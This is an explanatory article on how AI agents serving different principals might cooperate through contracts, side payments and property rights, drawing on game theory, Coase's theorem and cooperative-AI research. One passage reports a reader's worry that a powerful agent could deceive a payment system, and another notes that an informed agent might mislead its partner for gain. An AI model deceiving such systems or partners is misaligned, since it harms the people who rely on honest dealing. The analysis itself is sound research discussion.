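# Can AI agents with conflicting goals coordinate through contracts and property rights?

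## The question, and the game theory it needs

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. As people and firms hand more of their buying, scheduling and negotiating to agents, those agents more often meet others whose principals want something different. Contracts and property rights are one proposed way for agents with conflicting goals to work together without first agreeing on what is good.

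Suppose two companies share a rented computing cluster, and each has an agent that schedules its jobs. An agent can hold back and submit only the work its company needs that day, or it can flood the queue with everything the company might want. If both flood the queue, the cluster slows down and both companies lose money. Aligning each agent more closely with its company would not help, because each has already done what its company would want. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the general point that agents that are well aligned with their users will both cooperate and compete, as people do.

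One broad answer is to give both agents the same values, or at least to make each care what happens to the other's company. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. They want developers to build "prosocial" agents, which put some weight on everyone's welfare alongside their own payoff. The other answer is to leave the agents' goals alone and change the rules under which they meet, so that each serves its own principal better by cooperating. Contracts and property rights are rules of this kind. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, gives a practical reason for working on the rules. The operator of a platform where agents from many providers trade may have little control over the agents' goals. The operator also can't count on every provider having given its agent the same moral instructions, or on the agents still following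 those instructions under pressure to earn more. A designer can use both approaches, and Huang and colleagues agree that good rules are necessary but deny that they are enough.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this problem from the more familiar one of AI alignment. It calls getting an agent to want what its principal wants a "vertical" problem, in which one party is clearly in charge. Getting agents with different principals to deal with each other is a "horizontal" problem, and research on it takes the agents' preferences as given.

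### How far interests conflict

Whether rules can help at all depends on how much the agents' interests conflict. The economist Schelling (1980) illustrated different degrees of conflict with three versions of one story. Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty are on separate trains, unable to communicate, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station.

In one version, both men win a prize if they get off at the same station, whichever it is. Their interests are identical, so neither has any reason to cheat, but they may still fail because neither knows what the other will do. If one could signal his choice to the other, that would solve the problem, and they would not need a contract.

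In another version, Holmes wins if they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins if they get off at the same one. No contract can help here because their interests are exactly opposed, which means that their two payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome (a zero-sum game, if the total is zero). A payment between them doesn't change that total, and neither does tossing a coin between outcomes, which only averages equal totals. One party can gain over the present situation only if the other loses the same amount, so each would refuse any contract the other wanted. Schelling observed that threats and promises fail for the same reason. A player who would be hurt by one can ignore it and choose the strategy whose worst result is least bad.

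In the remaining version, both men gain if they get off at the same station, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at another. Schelling calls this a mixed-motive game, and it is the only one of the three in which a contract is useful.

Exact opposition is a stricter condition than it may look. Suppose two agents want the same hour on a machine, and the hour is worth 10 to one principal and 3 to the other. The agents disagree completely about who should have it, but if the agent whose principal values it at 3 holds the hour, the other can buy it for 5 and both principals gain. Schelling also saw that a conflict is no longer pure once one player can compensate the other for yielding. Adding a third player usually has the same effect, because any two of the three can then gain by combining against the other.

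So pure conflict should be rare. Dafoe and colleagues cite a catalogue of the 144 simplest games, in which two players have two choices each and only rank the outcomes. In the overwhelming majority of these games, the players have some common interest. The catalogue doesn't show how often each game occurs in the real world, and Dafoe and colleagues present the rarity of pure conflict there as a belief. But the machine-hour example suggests they are right wherever the parties have money.

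### The prisoner's dilemma

The cluster is a mixed-motive game, and with the right numbers it becomes the most famous of them. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. Let the payoffs here be each company's daily losses in thousands of dollars, with agent A's payoff first:

| | B holds back | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A floods** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

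*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses these payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma. The game is named after a story about two arrested robbers. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed. Holding back is like staying silent, which game theorists call cooperating, and flooding is like confessing, which they call defecting.

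If B holds back, A gets −1 by holding back and 0 by flooding. If B floods, A gets −3 by holding back and −2 by flooding. Flooding is better for A by 1 in either case, so A does not need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B, so both flood and each gets −2.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. An agent that switched to holding back would go from −2 to −3. The table has no other Nash equilibrium. If both agents hold back, either one gains by switching to flooding, and if only one floods, the other does better by flooding too. The prediction fits current systems rather well. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent language models almost always defect when they play such games once.

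Shared values would solve the problem if the agents shared enough of them. Flooding always gains the flooder 1 and costs the other company 2, so an agent would hold back if it valued a dollar of the other company's money at more than fifty cents of its own company's. At forty cents, it would still flood, even though it gave the other company's money some weight.

The agents can't solve this by promising each other restraint, because each would still have the same reason to flood as before. The standard name for such promises, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, is "cheap talk". Letting B move second, after seeing whether A has kept its word, doesn't help either, as we can see by working backwards from B's move. If A has held back, B gets −1 by holding back and 0 by flooding, so it floods. If A has flooded, B gets −3 by holding back and −2 by flooding, so it floods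 again. A can foresee that B will flood either way, which leaves A with −3 if it holds back and −2 if it floods, so A floods too.

Reasoning backward from the end matters once agents can make offers. Suppose a third party can enforce an agreement and A may make B a single offer. B announces that it will refuse any deal that leaves it with less than −0.5. If A believes this, it does best to propose that both hold back and that A pay B 0.5, which leaves A with −1.5 instead of the −2 it would get without a deal. B has no reason to change its policy either, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But B's threat is empty, because if A offered mutual restraint with no payment, B would accept and get −1 rather than refuse and get −2. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring that the strategies remain a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game on, including points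 the players never expect to reach. Most results about contracts between agents use it for that reason.

### What there is to gain, and how to divide it

Moving from mutual flooding to mutual restraint takes each company from −2 to −1. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Mutual flooding is the only outcome in the table that allows one. If A floods while B holds back, every alternative is worse for A, so the outcome is Pareto-optimal even though B's company bears the whole loss. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive situation where a Pareto improvement was still possible. By that definition mutual flooding counts as conflict but one-sided exploitation does not, so an outcome can be unfair without counting as conflict.

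Social welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs. It is −2 when both hold back, −3 when one floods and −4 when both do. Mutual restraint is efficient because it maximises social welfare. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, here −2 each. The surplus is the amount by which an agreement raises their total payoff, here 2, since the total rises from −4 to −2.

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) shows how much conflict a two-player game contains by splitting it into a purely cooperative game and a purely competitive one, which add up to the original. The cooperative part gives both players the average of their payoffs in each outcome, and the competitive part is the remainder. For the cluster, the cooperative part is −1 for each company when both agents hold back, −1.5 when one floods and −2 when both do, so it improves with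 every agent that holds back. The competitive part is zero when the agents act alike. When only one floods, it shifts 1.5 from the other company to the flooder's. A contract that cancelled this shift would leave both agents wanting the same thing.

In the cluster, restraint benefits both companies equally, and they could agree to it without either paying the other. In many situations the parties are affected unequally, and the efficient outcome may leave one of them worse off than no deal. Kalai and Kalai give the example of two hot-dog vendors who choose each day between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. One vendor earns $3 a customer and the other $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. Without a deal, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. The total would be highest, at $680, if the $3 vendor had the beach alone. But the $1 vendor would then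 earn $80 at the airport, $20 less than before, and would refuse.

A payment changes this, because any sum between $20 and $300 from the beach vendor to the airport vendor leaves both better off. Kalai and Kalai's solution is $160, which splits the surplus of $280 equally and gives the vendors $440 and $240. The calculation assumes transferable utility, meaning that a payment costs the payer as much as it benefits the receiver, which is roughly true of money. If the vendors could make binding agreements but no payments, a standard bargaining rule from the mathematician John Nash would have them toss a coin for the beach, and their total would average only $560.

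### What contracts need in place of shared values

Contracts spare the agents from having to agree about what matters. In return they make four demands, and each of them can fail.

Outcomes must be verifiable, meaning that whoever enforces the contract, and not just the parties to it, can establish what happened. If the cluster's log records the total load but not whose jobs produced it, a clause against flooding cannot be enforced. Christoffersen and colleagues formally state a version of this condition, under which what follows a breach must differ from what follows compliance and must reveal who committed the breach. Huang and colleagues base much of their case for prosocial agents on the difficulty of meeting such conditions. The classical theory assumes that an enforcer can observe every action and that the rules can provide for every contingency, which they think is unrealistic in complex,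 open-ended environments.

The parties also need something to pay with. Without payments, the vendors lose $120 of the available total, and in other cases there may be no deal at all. An agent can pay only with what its principal has made available to it. Some goods also lose value when they change hands. Tewolde and colleagues mention an item its owner is emotionally attached to, which will be worth less to whoever receives it.

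Agreements also need enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an argument from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Two neighbours agree to help build each other's houses. Once the first house stands, its owner can break the promise and get the neighbour's labour for nothing. Hobbes's remedy was a government strong enough to make people worse off for breaking promises than for keeping them. For the cluster, that means an expected penalty greater than the 1 an agent gains by flooding. Hobbes also concluded that only an undivided ruler would do. Few political theorists now agree with that conclusion, but many accept his diagnosis.

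A neighbour left without a house has a motive to take the finished one, and its owner, foreseeing this, has a motive to strike first. People in that position spend their resources guarding what they hold and never get as far as making deals. Bargaining therefore requires recognised starting rights, meaning that people accept who holds what before anyone trades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example that depends on such rights. Bill has a blue cap and prefers red, Rose has a red cap and prefers blue, and each would most like to have both. If each must choose separately whether to hand over a cap, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and they keep the caps they like less. The example assumes that each can keep their own cap. If Rose could take Bill's, failing to make a deal would no longer leave them with one cap each, and she would have little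 reason to offer him hers.

Starting rights also determine who pays whom. In the machine-hour example, one agent's principal values the hour at 3. If that agent holds the right to the hour, its principal can sell it for 5. If the other agent holds the right, the hour goes to the same use, but the first principal gets nothing.

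## Property rights and exchange

A property right gives its holder the power to decide how a thing is used, to keep others from using it, and to transfer these powers to someone else. The company that owns the machine-hour can run its own job, turn other jobs away or sell the hour. Its agent exercises these powers, but the right belongs to the company as principal.

Someone can hold some of the powers of ownership without the others. If the cluster's operator hands out reservations that nobody may resell, a company that values an hour at 3 can hold it while another that values it at 10 goes without. The economist Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that a landowner owns a right to carry out a "circumscribed list of actions" on the land, rather than the land itself. Other people may have a right to cross the land, and the law may forbid some kinds of building. On a shared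 computer, an agent's credentials are close to being such a list, because they specify which operations it may perform.

A property right, unlike possession, continues after someone else takes the thing owned. An agent running its job on the machine possesses the hour, whether or not its principal has a right to it, and loses possession when a faster or stronger agent pushes the job off. If the principal owns the hour, it keeps its right, because others still recognise it as the owner and someone will make the taker return the hour or pay for it. A property right also holds against more parties than a contractual claim, which holds only against whoever made the promise. If the operator promises the hour to one company and then gives it to another, the first can demand compensation from the operator but has no contractual claim against the second, which broke no promise. If the first company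 owned the hour, it could demand it from either the operator or the second company.

Exchange needs recognised starting rights, and those rights must bind everyone. A company will pay 5 for the hour only if everyone else, not just the seller, will then refrain from using it.

### Coase's argument

Coase was writing about externalities, which are effects of someone's action on others that do not enter the actor's own payoff. Most economists wanted to tax whoever caused a harmful effect or make them pay for the damage. Coase replied that preventing harm to one party harms the other. A confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door, but stopping the machinery would have harmed the confectioner. The economic problem was to avoid the more serious harm, and the two neighbours might be able to do that themselves.

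His main example has cattle straying onto a neighbour's crops. A herd of two destroys $3 worth of crops a year, and a third steer raises the loss to $6. If the rancher has to pay for damage, the third steer costs him an extra $3. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer up to $3 a year to keep the herd at two, and the rancher gives up that $3 by keeping the third steer. Under either rule he keeps it only if it earns him more than $3.

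The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose agent A's job is worth 60 to company A but slows the machine so much that company B loses 100.

| Right | If they make no deal | Deal | Company A ends with | Company B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B may forbid the job | The job does not run | None | 0 | 0 |
| A may run the job | The job runs (60 for A, −100 for B) | B pays A 80 to stop | 80 | −80 |

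If B may forbid the job, A would have to pay at least 100 for permission to do something worth 60, so they make no deal. If A may run the job, B gains by paying A anything less than 100 not to run it, and A gains by accepting anything more than 60. A price of 80 splits the surplus of 40 equally. The job does not run in either case, but B is 80 poorer in the second. If the job were worth 150 to A, it would run in both cases, and A would pay B 125 for permission in the first and nothing in the second.

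The economist George Stigler named this result the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. It makes two claims: the parties reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the right, and they reach the same outcome each time. Coase openly assumed only competitive markets for the farmer's and rancher's products, costless dealing and an initial assignment of rights. Later economists disagreed about what else the theorem needs. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, found dozens of statements of it, many of them inconsistent with each other, and set out a version that he considers provable. Efficiency needs two premises:

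- The parties are rational, so they don't pass up a deal that benefits them.
- Transacting costs nothing. Medema takes this to mean that rights cover every use, that payments can transfer any gain, and that everyone can learn everything relevant for free, including what the others want.

The claim that the outcome is always the same needs two more:

- What a party would pay for the thing does not depend on how rich it is.
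- Each party has enough money to back up its valuation.

Company B fails the last condition if it has only 50 to spend. It can't offer the 60 that A needs, so the job runs if A holds the right and stops if B does. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) also lists the condition that there is no endowment effect, which is the tendency to demand more for giving something up than one would have paid to get it.

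People bargain efficiently when experiments come close to meeting these premises. Medema reports that participants in one series of experiments reached efficient bargains about 95% of the time when they knew everybody's payoffs. But when the legal scholar Farnsworth asked the lawyers in 20 real nuisance cases whether the parties had bargained after the court's decision, the lawyers said nobody had tried. They blamed bad feeling between the parties and a reluctance to sell such rights for cash. When California made ranchers responsible for straying cattle in the nineteenth century, crop output rose significantly, although the theorem's second claim implies that the change in the law should have made no difference.

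None of this refutes the theorem, because its premises did not hold. But it suggests that easy communication would not be enough to secure a deal. An AI agent will refuse to deal if its principal holds a grudge, even if the agent has none.

### What an undefined right costs

Now suppose that nobody has settled whether company A may run its job. Each company has a reason to spend resources on getting its way. Its agent might send thousands of duplicate requests, or occupy the machine in advance to keep the other agent off. Economists model this as a contest for a prize worth V to each rival. In the simplest version, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If A spends a and B spends b, A's expected gain is

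V × a/(a + b) − a.

An extra dollar from A raises its chance of winning by b/(a + b)², so A keeps spending until V × b/(a + b)² equals 1. Two equal rivals spend the same amount, so a = b, the condition becomes V/(4a) = 1, and each spends V/4. Together they use up half the value of the prize, and each has the same even chance of winning as if neither had spent anything.

In the example, V is 80, because holding the right leaves company A with 80 instead of 0 and company B with 0 instead of −80. So each company spends 20, and their combined spending of 40 equals the whole surplus they would later gain by bargaining to stop the job. An operator could save them this 40 by assigning the right to either company in advance. With n equal rivals, total spending is V(n − 1)/n, so it rises from half of V with two rivals to 90% with ten.

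The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas used models of this kind to study when people fight over things and when they produce and trade. The outcome depends largely on how much a small effort raises the chance of winning. If neither rival has spent anything and each has an even chance, a first dollar is worth spending only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 1/V, which is 1.25 percentage points for a prize of 80. If it raises the chance by less, and further dollars do no better, neither rival spends anything and they can live in peace without recognised rights. This peace is impossible in the simple contest above, because the first dollar turns an even chance into a certainty. A scheduler that ignored duplicate requests would remove one way of fighting by making extra requests useless.

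Rivals could also agree to split the prize without arming, which would leave each with V/2 instead of V/4. But if the stronger side gets the larger share, each has the same reason to arm as before, and each can end up spending V/4 on arms even if they never fight. To avoid this, each must be able to rely on the other not to arm, which requires either enforcement or defences that make arming pointless.

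### How cheap bargaining can become

Coase called costless transactions "a very unrealistic assumption" and devoted much of his article to what happens without it. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other party, telling them what is on offer, negotiating, writing the contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. In the example, a deal to stop the job creates a surplus of 40. If making the deal costs more than 40, the companies won't make it, and the job will run whenever A holds the right. The initial assignment of the right then affects whether the job runs as well as who pays. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), Coase described the theorem as a "stepping stone" towards the study of economies with positive transaction costs. Such economies also have other ways to handle the conflict. A single firm that owned both agents could order A's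 job to stop, and a regulator could forbid it, though both have costs too.

AI agents could make bargaining much cheaper. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, argues that governments impose blunt rules largely because the people affected can't find each other and negotiate cheaply. He imagines a street where the agent of a family whose child has asthma broadcasts a high price for letting diesel trucks through. A delivery truck's agent then either pays the residents or picks another route, and the residents' agents drop the price to zero for a neighbour on her way to hospital. Krier expects that work costing $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies in computation, which would make even small bargains worthwhile.

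Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost, because most of the present cost is people's time. An agent can hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for months, so it could start looking for a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. It could also take on deals too small to be worth a person's attention.

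Other transaction costs are harder to reduce. An agent has to know what its principal wants, and the principal may be unable to say. Shahidi and colleagues contrast selling a house, where the agent mostly needs to know how its principal weighs price against speed, with buying one, where dozens of features matter and the buyer may never have ranked them. Sellers can also respond to better comparison shopping by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making search easier, but those differences largely persisted.

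Messages that take little effort to write can also create more work for the people who receive them. If an agent can write a tailored job application with almost no effort, employers get far more applications and have to spend more on sorting them. The applications also become less informative, since tailoring one no longer shows that a candidate is serious. A reader of Krier's essay made the same objection on the website of its publisher, the Cosmos Institute. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by restoring some of the cost to senders, for example by charging people to post.

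Cheap computation also doesn't stop a party from bluffing, hiding what a deal is worth to it, or holding out when a deal needs everyone's consent. Deals still have to be enforced, too. Krier hopes that reputation systems and automatic escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have performed, will handle much of the enforcement. But if the trucking company refuses to pay, his scheme still needs a court. Another reader of the essay worried that a more powerful agent could deceive the payment system itself, which would favour whoever could afford the best agent.

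Even if agents can bargain with little effort, they may not bargain well. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people with agents running on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models. The agents captured 62% of the available surplus and people captured 59%. Players had only partial information, and in that case no set of rules can guarantee full efficiency while also giving everyone a reason to be honest. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that agents writing their own contracts performed poorly when the parties were in unequal positions. That may matter a good deal for property rights, which usually put the parties in unequal positions because the owner can refuse and the other party has to ask.

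Learning agents seem able to carry out simpler kinds of trade, even without language. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) trained agents by trial and error in a simulated world where they could produce, consume and barter goods. When the researchers changed supply or demand, the agents' production, consumption and prices moved in the directions that textbook economics predicts. In some settings, prices also varied with which goods were locally abundant. But the results depended on design choices, including which bartering actions the agents could use.

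*Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (2024) addresses Coase's problem more directly. It studies two players who must learn their own payoffs by trying different actions, where one player's action affects the other. In this model, a property right is the ability to make payments that influence what the other player does. With these payments, the players can still learn to reach the efficient outcome, even though they start without the full knowledge that Coase's theorem assumes. In both studies the designers supplied the means of exchange, so the agents did not have to work out who owned what.

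### Where ownership is hard to define

A machine-hour is easy to own because only one company can use it. Data is different because a copy costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. Suppose a dataset costs 90 to produce and is worth 70, 50 and 20 to three companies. The total value is highest, at 140, if all three have it. If a property right lets the producer exclude non-payers, but it must charge everyone the same price, it does best to charge 50. It sells two copies and covers its costs, but the third company goes without a copy that is worth 20 to it and would have cost almost nothing to provide. If the producer can't exclude anyone, all three companies wait for a free copy and nobody makes the dataset.

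Agents might reduce that waste. Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent that reveals its principal's preferences makes personalised prices possible. The producer could then offer the third company a copy for 20, but it could also charge the first company 70, so buyers as a group might end up worse off even as the waste disappeared. The law on such goods is also unsettled. Platforms have used lawsuits, technical rules and terms of service to keep outside agents from reading their content, which the agents' providers can see as an attempt to shut out competition. Cloudflare has introduced a system that lets websites charge agents for each visit, which is easier to justify than charging for the text itself because every visit uses server capacity.

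Agents can also be copied, which causes trouble for any rule that gives rights to agents instead of their principals. Suppose the operator gives every agent an equal chance of getting the right in the earlier example. Each company can improve its chances by running more copies, so the companies compete by spending on copies instead of other things. With a prize of $80, each company still wastes $20, whether that buys 20 copies at a dollar each or 2,000 at a cent each. The operator can avoid this by giving each company one chance, but then it needs to know which company each agent belongs to. Shahidi and colleagues discuss digital identity documents and systems for proving that an account belongs to a unique human, and they expect fake identities to become harder to detect as agents spread.

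When nobody owns a resource, payments can attract the behaviour they were meant to stop. If anyone may join the cluster's queue, company B can pay company A to stay out, but other companies may then join in the hope of being paid too. Medema calls this the problem of "open classes". Land around an airport is a closed class because somebody already owns every plot. The price of the land includes the value of any compensation for noise, so newcomers gain nothing by moving in to collect it. An operator can close the queue by creating a fixed number of slots and assigning each one to an owner. Coase developed his argument from a similar case, radio frequencies, which the US government was allocating by decree. He proposed making them private property, arguing that owners could sort out interference between stations and sell frequencies to whoever valued them most.

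Someone still has to decide who gets the slots initially, because bargaining can't begin without an initial allocation. Krier treats this as a collective choice. He would start with the rights that courts have already established and leave changes to democratic politics, which he thinks agents could improve. This is sensible for noise and traffic, where there is plenty of law to draw on, but it offers less guidance on newer questions, such as whether an agent may read a website against the owner's wishes. And because the initial allocation is worth 80 to each company in the example, each has a motive to continue the contest politically by trying to influence whoever makes the decision.

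Critics of Coase objected that his reasoning could make victims pay to avoid harm. Medema answers that the theorem is not a recommendation, only a claim that the parties will reach the same efficient outcome whether or not victims pay. He is right, but this means the theorem gives no reason to prefer one allocation of rights to another. A practical objection to giving anyone a right to cause harm is that the holder may threaten harm just to be paid not to cause it.

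Coase suggested that when bargaining is expensive, the right should go to whoever can use it most productively. An operator following that advice would let company B forbid the job, and the job would stop without payment or negotiation. But the advice measures productivity in money. If company B were a small business that stood to lose only 50, the same rule would let company A run its job, even if losing 50 would close company B.

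## Contracts that change what each agent gains

Property rights don't solve the cluster problem if both companies have a right to submit jobs, because each agent still gains 1 by flooding, whatever the other does. A formal contract can remove that gain. In such a contract, the parties agree before they act to a binding schedule of side payments, which are transfers between them that depend on what they do.

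Christoffersen and colleagues developed this idea for agents that learn by trial and error. One agent proposes a contract that states how much each agent pays or receives for every situation and every combination of actions. These payments always add up to zero. The contract takes effect only if every other agent accepts it. The agents then play the game, still free to choose any action, and the payments follow automatically.

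Contracts can cover games that last for many moves. Christoffersen and colleagues define them for Markov games, in which players act and collect rewards in each state, and their actions influence which state comes next. Sharing the cluster for a month is a Markov game if today's backlog depends on yesterday's jobs. A contract for it could charge agents more for flooding the queue when it is already long.

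### A fine for flooding

Suppose agent A proposes that whoever floods must pay 1.5 to the other company. If both flood, the two fines cancel out. The payoffs become:

| | B holds back | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **A floods** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A gets −1 by holding back and −1.5 by flooding. If B floods, A gets −1.5 by holding back and −2 by flooding. Holding back is now better for A by 0.5 in either case, and likewise for B. Both hold back, neither pays the fine, and together the companies lose 2 instead of 4.

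Any fine above 1 would have this effect. A fine of exactly 1.5 also cancels the competitive part of the game, as Kalai and Kalai define it, so the two companies now have equal payoffs in every cell.

The contract has to cover both agents. If only A could be fined, A would hold back and B would flood, leaving company A with −3 instead of the −2 it gets with no contract. The contract can describe the payment as a fine for flooding or a reward for holding back with the same effect, because either way one company pays the other only when exactly one agent floods.

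### Gifts and promises of actions

A gift is also a transfer that adds up to zero, but the giver pays it whatever the other player does. If company A gives company B 1.5 unconditionally, flooding still earns B exactly 1 more than holding back. A also has no reason to give, because in a game played once it is always 1.5 richer if it keeps the money. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) prove in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* that, in general, adding gifts to a game played once doesn't change the equilibria in which players don't randomise, and that nobody gives anything in those equilibria.

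Gifts can still help agents learn to reach a good equilibrium that already exists. Wang and colleagues studied a game in which two hunters get 2 each if they hunt a stag together and 1 each if they gather mushrooms, while a hunter who goes alone loses 2, 6 or 10, depending on the version. Hunting together and gathering are both equilibria, but learning agents often settle for mushrooms because a lone hunter loses so much. Agents that could give each other gifts did so early in training, which reduced the loss from hunting alone, and they learned to hunt together more often. The prisoner's dilemma has no good equilibrium that gifts could help agents reach. Gifts can do more in a repeated game, because a player can make its later behaviour depend on whether it received one.

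Agents can also promise particular actions instead of payments. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, tested this in a three-player game in which each player starts with five chips. On each turn, a player must give away one of its own chips or discard it. Whoever ends with the most chips wins a prize of 1, and tied winners share it. Two players who swap chips can win half the prize each, whereas all three get a third if everyone discards. Agents without contracts learned to discard. The researchers then let agents offer each other pairs of actions, and when two offers matched, the program made both agents carry them out. When two agents could make these contracts and the third could not, the two learned to swap chips and the third won nothing.

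Such promises work when each side can do something the other wants. They would also work in the cluster, where each agent could promise to hold back if the other does. But they would not get the $1 hot-dog vendor to go to the airport, because the other vendor could make up for the loss only with a payment or a coin toss for the beach.

### The proposer's advantage

The fine of 1.5 leaves each company with −1, so they share the surplus of 2 equally. Agent A can do better by adding a signing payment, which B's company owes as soon as B accepts. If that payment is 1, both agents still hold back, but A's company ends up with 0 and B's with −2. B's company gets no more than it would without a contract, so A's company takes the whole surplus.

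In the only equilibrium, A asks for a signing payment of 1 and B accepts, even though B gains nothing from the deal. If B refused a payment of 1, A could ask for 0.99, which B would accept because it would gain 0.01. But A would do better by asking for 0.999, and so on, so it would never have a best offer. If A asked for more than 1, B would refuse and A would lose its share of the surplus.

If company B had been the proposer, it would have ended up with 0 and company A with −2. So the division depends on who makes the offer, not on who contributes more or needs the money more. In the vendors' case, if the $3 vendor proposes, it offers $20 for the beach and ends up with $580, while the $1 vendor gets $100. If the $1 vendor proposes, it asks for $300 and ends up with $380, while the $3 vendor gets $300. The right to propose is worth $280 to either vendor, which is the entire surplus.

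The other player's only protection is its veto. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, describe a game that shows what can happen without one. Two players each decide whether to switch to a new arrangement. If neither switches, both get 0. If only one does, both get −2. If both do, the first gets 10 and the second gets −3. If the first player can bind itself to a payment without the second's consent, it needs to promise only slightly more than 1, to be paid if both switch. A second player that expects the first to switch then does slightly better by switching too, and ends up with just above −2 instead of the 0 it would have had without the offer. With a veto, the second player could insist on at least 0, and the first would have to pay at least 3. The total is 7 in both cases, so the veto affects only how it is divided.

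Learning agents discover this advantage on their own. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) paired an agent that could see its whole environment but not act in it with an agent that could act but saw only part of it. The informed agent made a take-it-or-leave-it offer stating how often it would recommend what was best for the other agent rather than for itself, and what share of the other agent's reward it wanted in return. If the other agent refused, it had to act alone.

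The informed agent learned to take much of what the other agent gained from the information. As the theory predicts, it charged more when the other agent could see less, because an agent that would do badly alone will accept a worse deal. The payments also improved the advice. Sreenivas and Larson show that once the informed agent's share is large enough, it does best by always recommending what is best for the other agent, because it earns more from that agent's success than from misleading it.

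### Why every equilibrium is efficient

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that the cluster result holds much more widely. In any Markov game where all players can see the full state and the set of allowed contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts maximises social welfare. This is stronger than showing that contracts make an efficient outcome possible, because it also rules out inefficient equilibria.

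Let player 1 be the proposer, and let W be the highest total payoff the players can reach. Let dᵢ be what player i gets without a contract. In the cluster, W and company B's d are both −2.

The proof begins with a limit on what the proposer can get. Player i refuses any contract that would leave it with less than dᵢ. The payments add up to zero, so no contract can raise the total above W. Player 1 gets whatever part of the total the others don't, which is at most

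W − (d₂ + d₃ + … + dₙ).

The limit also holds without a contract, because the others then get exactly their dᵢ and the total is still at most W. For agent A in the cluster, the limit is −2 − (−2) = 0.

The proposer can get as close to this limit as it likes. It chooses an efficient plan that says what everyone should do in every state and proposes a fine for each departure, shared among the other players. It sets the fine high enough that each share more than covers any harm the departure could do. A player that follows the plan is then sure to get at least its part of the efficient outcome, because the fines compensate it if others depart. In the cluster, a fine above 2 is enough, since an agent that held back while the other flooded would get more than −1. These parts add up to W, and the total can't exceed W, so no player can get more than its part unless another gets less than it could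 have secured. Play under this contract is therefore efficient.

Player 1, the proposer, then adds signing payments that leave each of the other players with dᵢ plus a tiny amount. The others all gain by signing, so they sign, and player 1 gets the limit minus those tiny amounts, which it can make as small as it likes. If an equilibrium gave player 1 less than the limit, it could do better by proposing this contract with small enough amounts, so player 1 must get exactly the limit in every equilibrium.

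Finally, the proposer can reach the limit only if play is efficient. Suppose agent A got 0 in an outcome where the companies' total was −3. Company B would then get −3, but it could get −2 by refusing, so it would have refused. With any number of players, the others get at least dᵢ each, so player 1 can get W − (d₂ + … + dₙ) only if the total is W. The proposer's self-interest makes the outcome efficient, because any waste would reduce its own share.

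This argument treats dᵢ as a fixed number. That is reasonable if players look only at the current state when they act, because a refused offer is no longer part of that state. But suppose a game without contracts has two equilibria, one that gives the proposer 10 and the other player nothing, and one that does the reverse. The best possible total is 12. If the players would settle on the first equilibrium when the proposer made no offer, and on the second after any refusal, the other player would refuse anything less than 10. The proposer could get at most 2 by making an offer, so it would make none, and the total would stay at 10. A similar problem arises when several players must accept at the same time. Since one refusal cancels the contract, players who each expect another to refuse have no reason to accept.

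### Assumptions behind the theorem

Full information matters because the proposer has to know what the others would accept. Suppose that company B would lose only 1.5 if both agents flooded, but agent A believes B would lose 2. A asks for a signing payment of 1, which would leave B with −2, so B refuses. Both agents then flood, even though a smaller signing payment would have left both companies better off. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the later journal version of the work, proves that a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare even when players see only part of the state. This weaker result is a reason to allow more kinds of contract, but it doesn't guarantee the best outcome.

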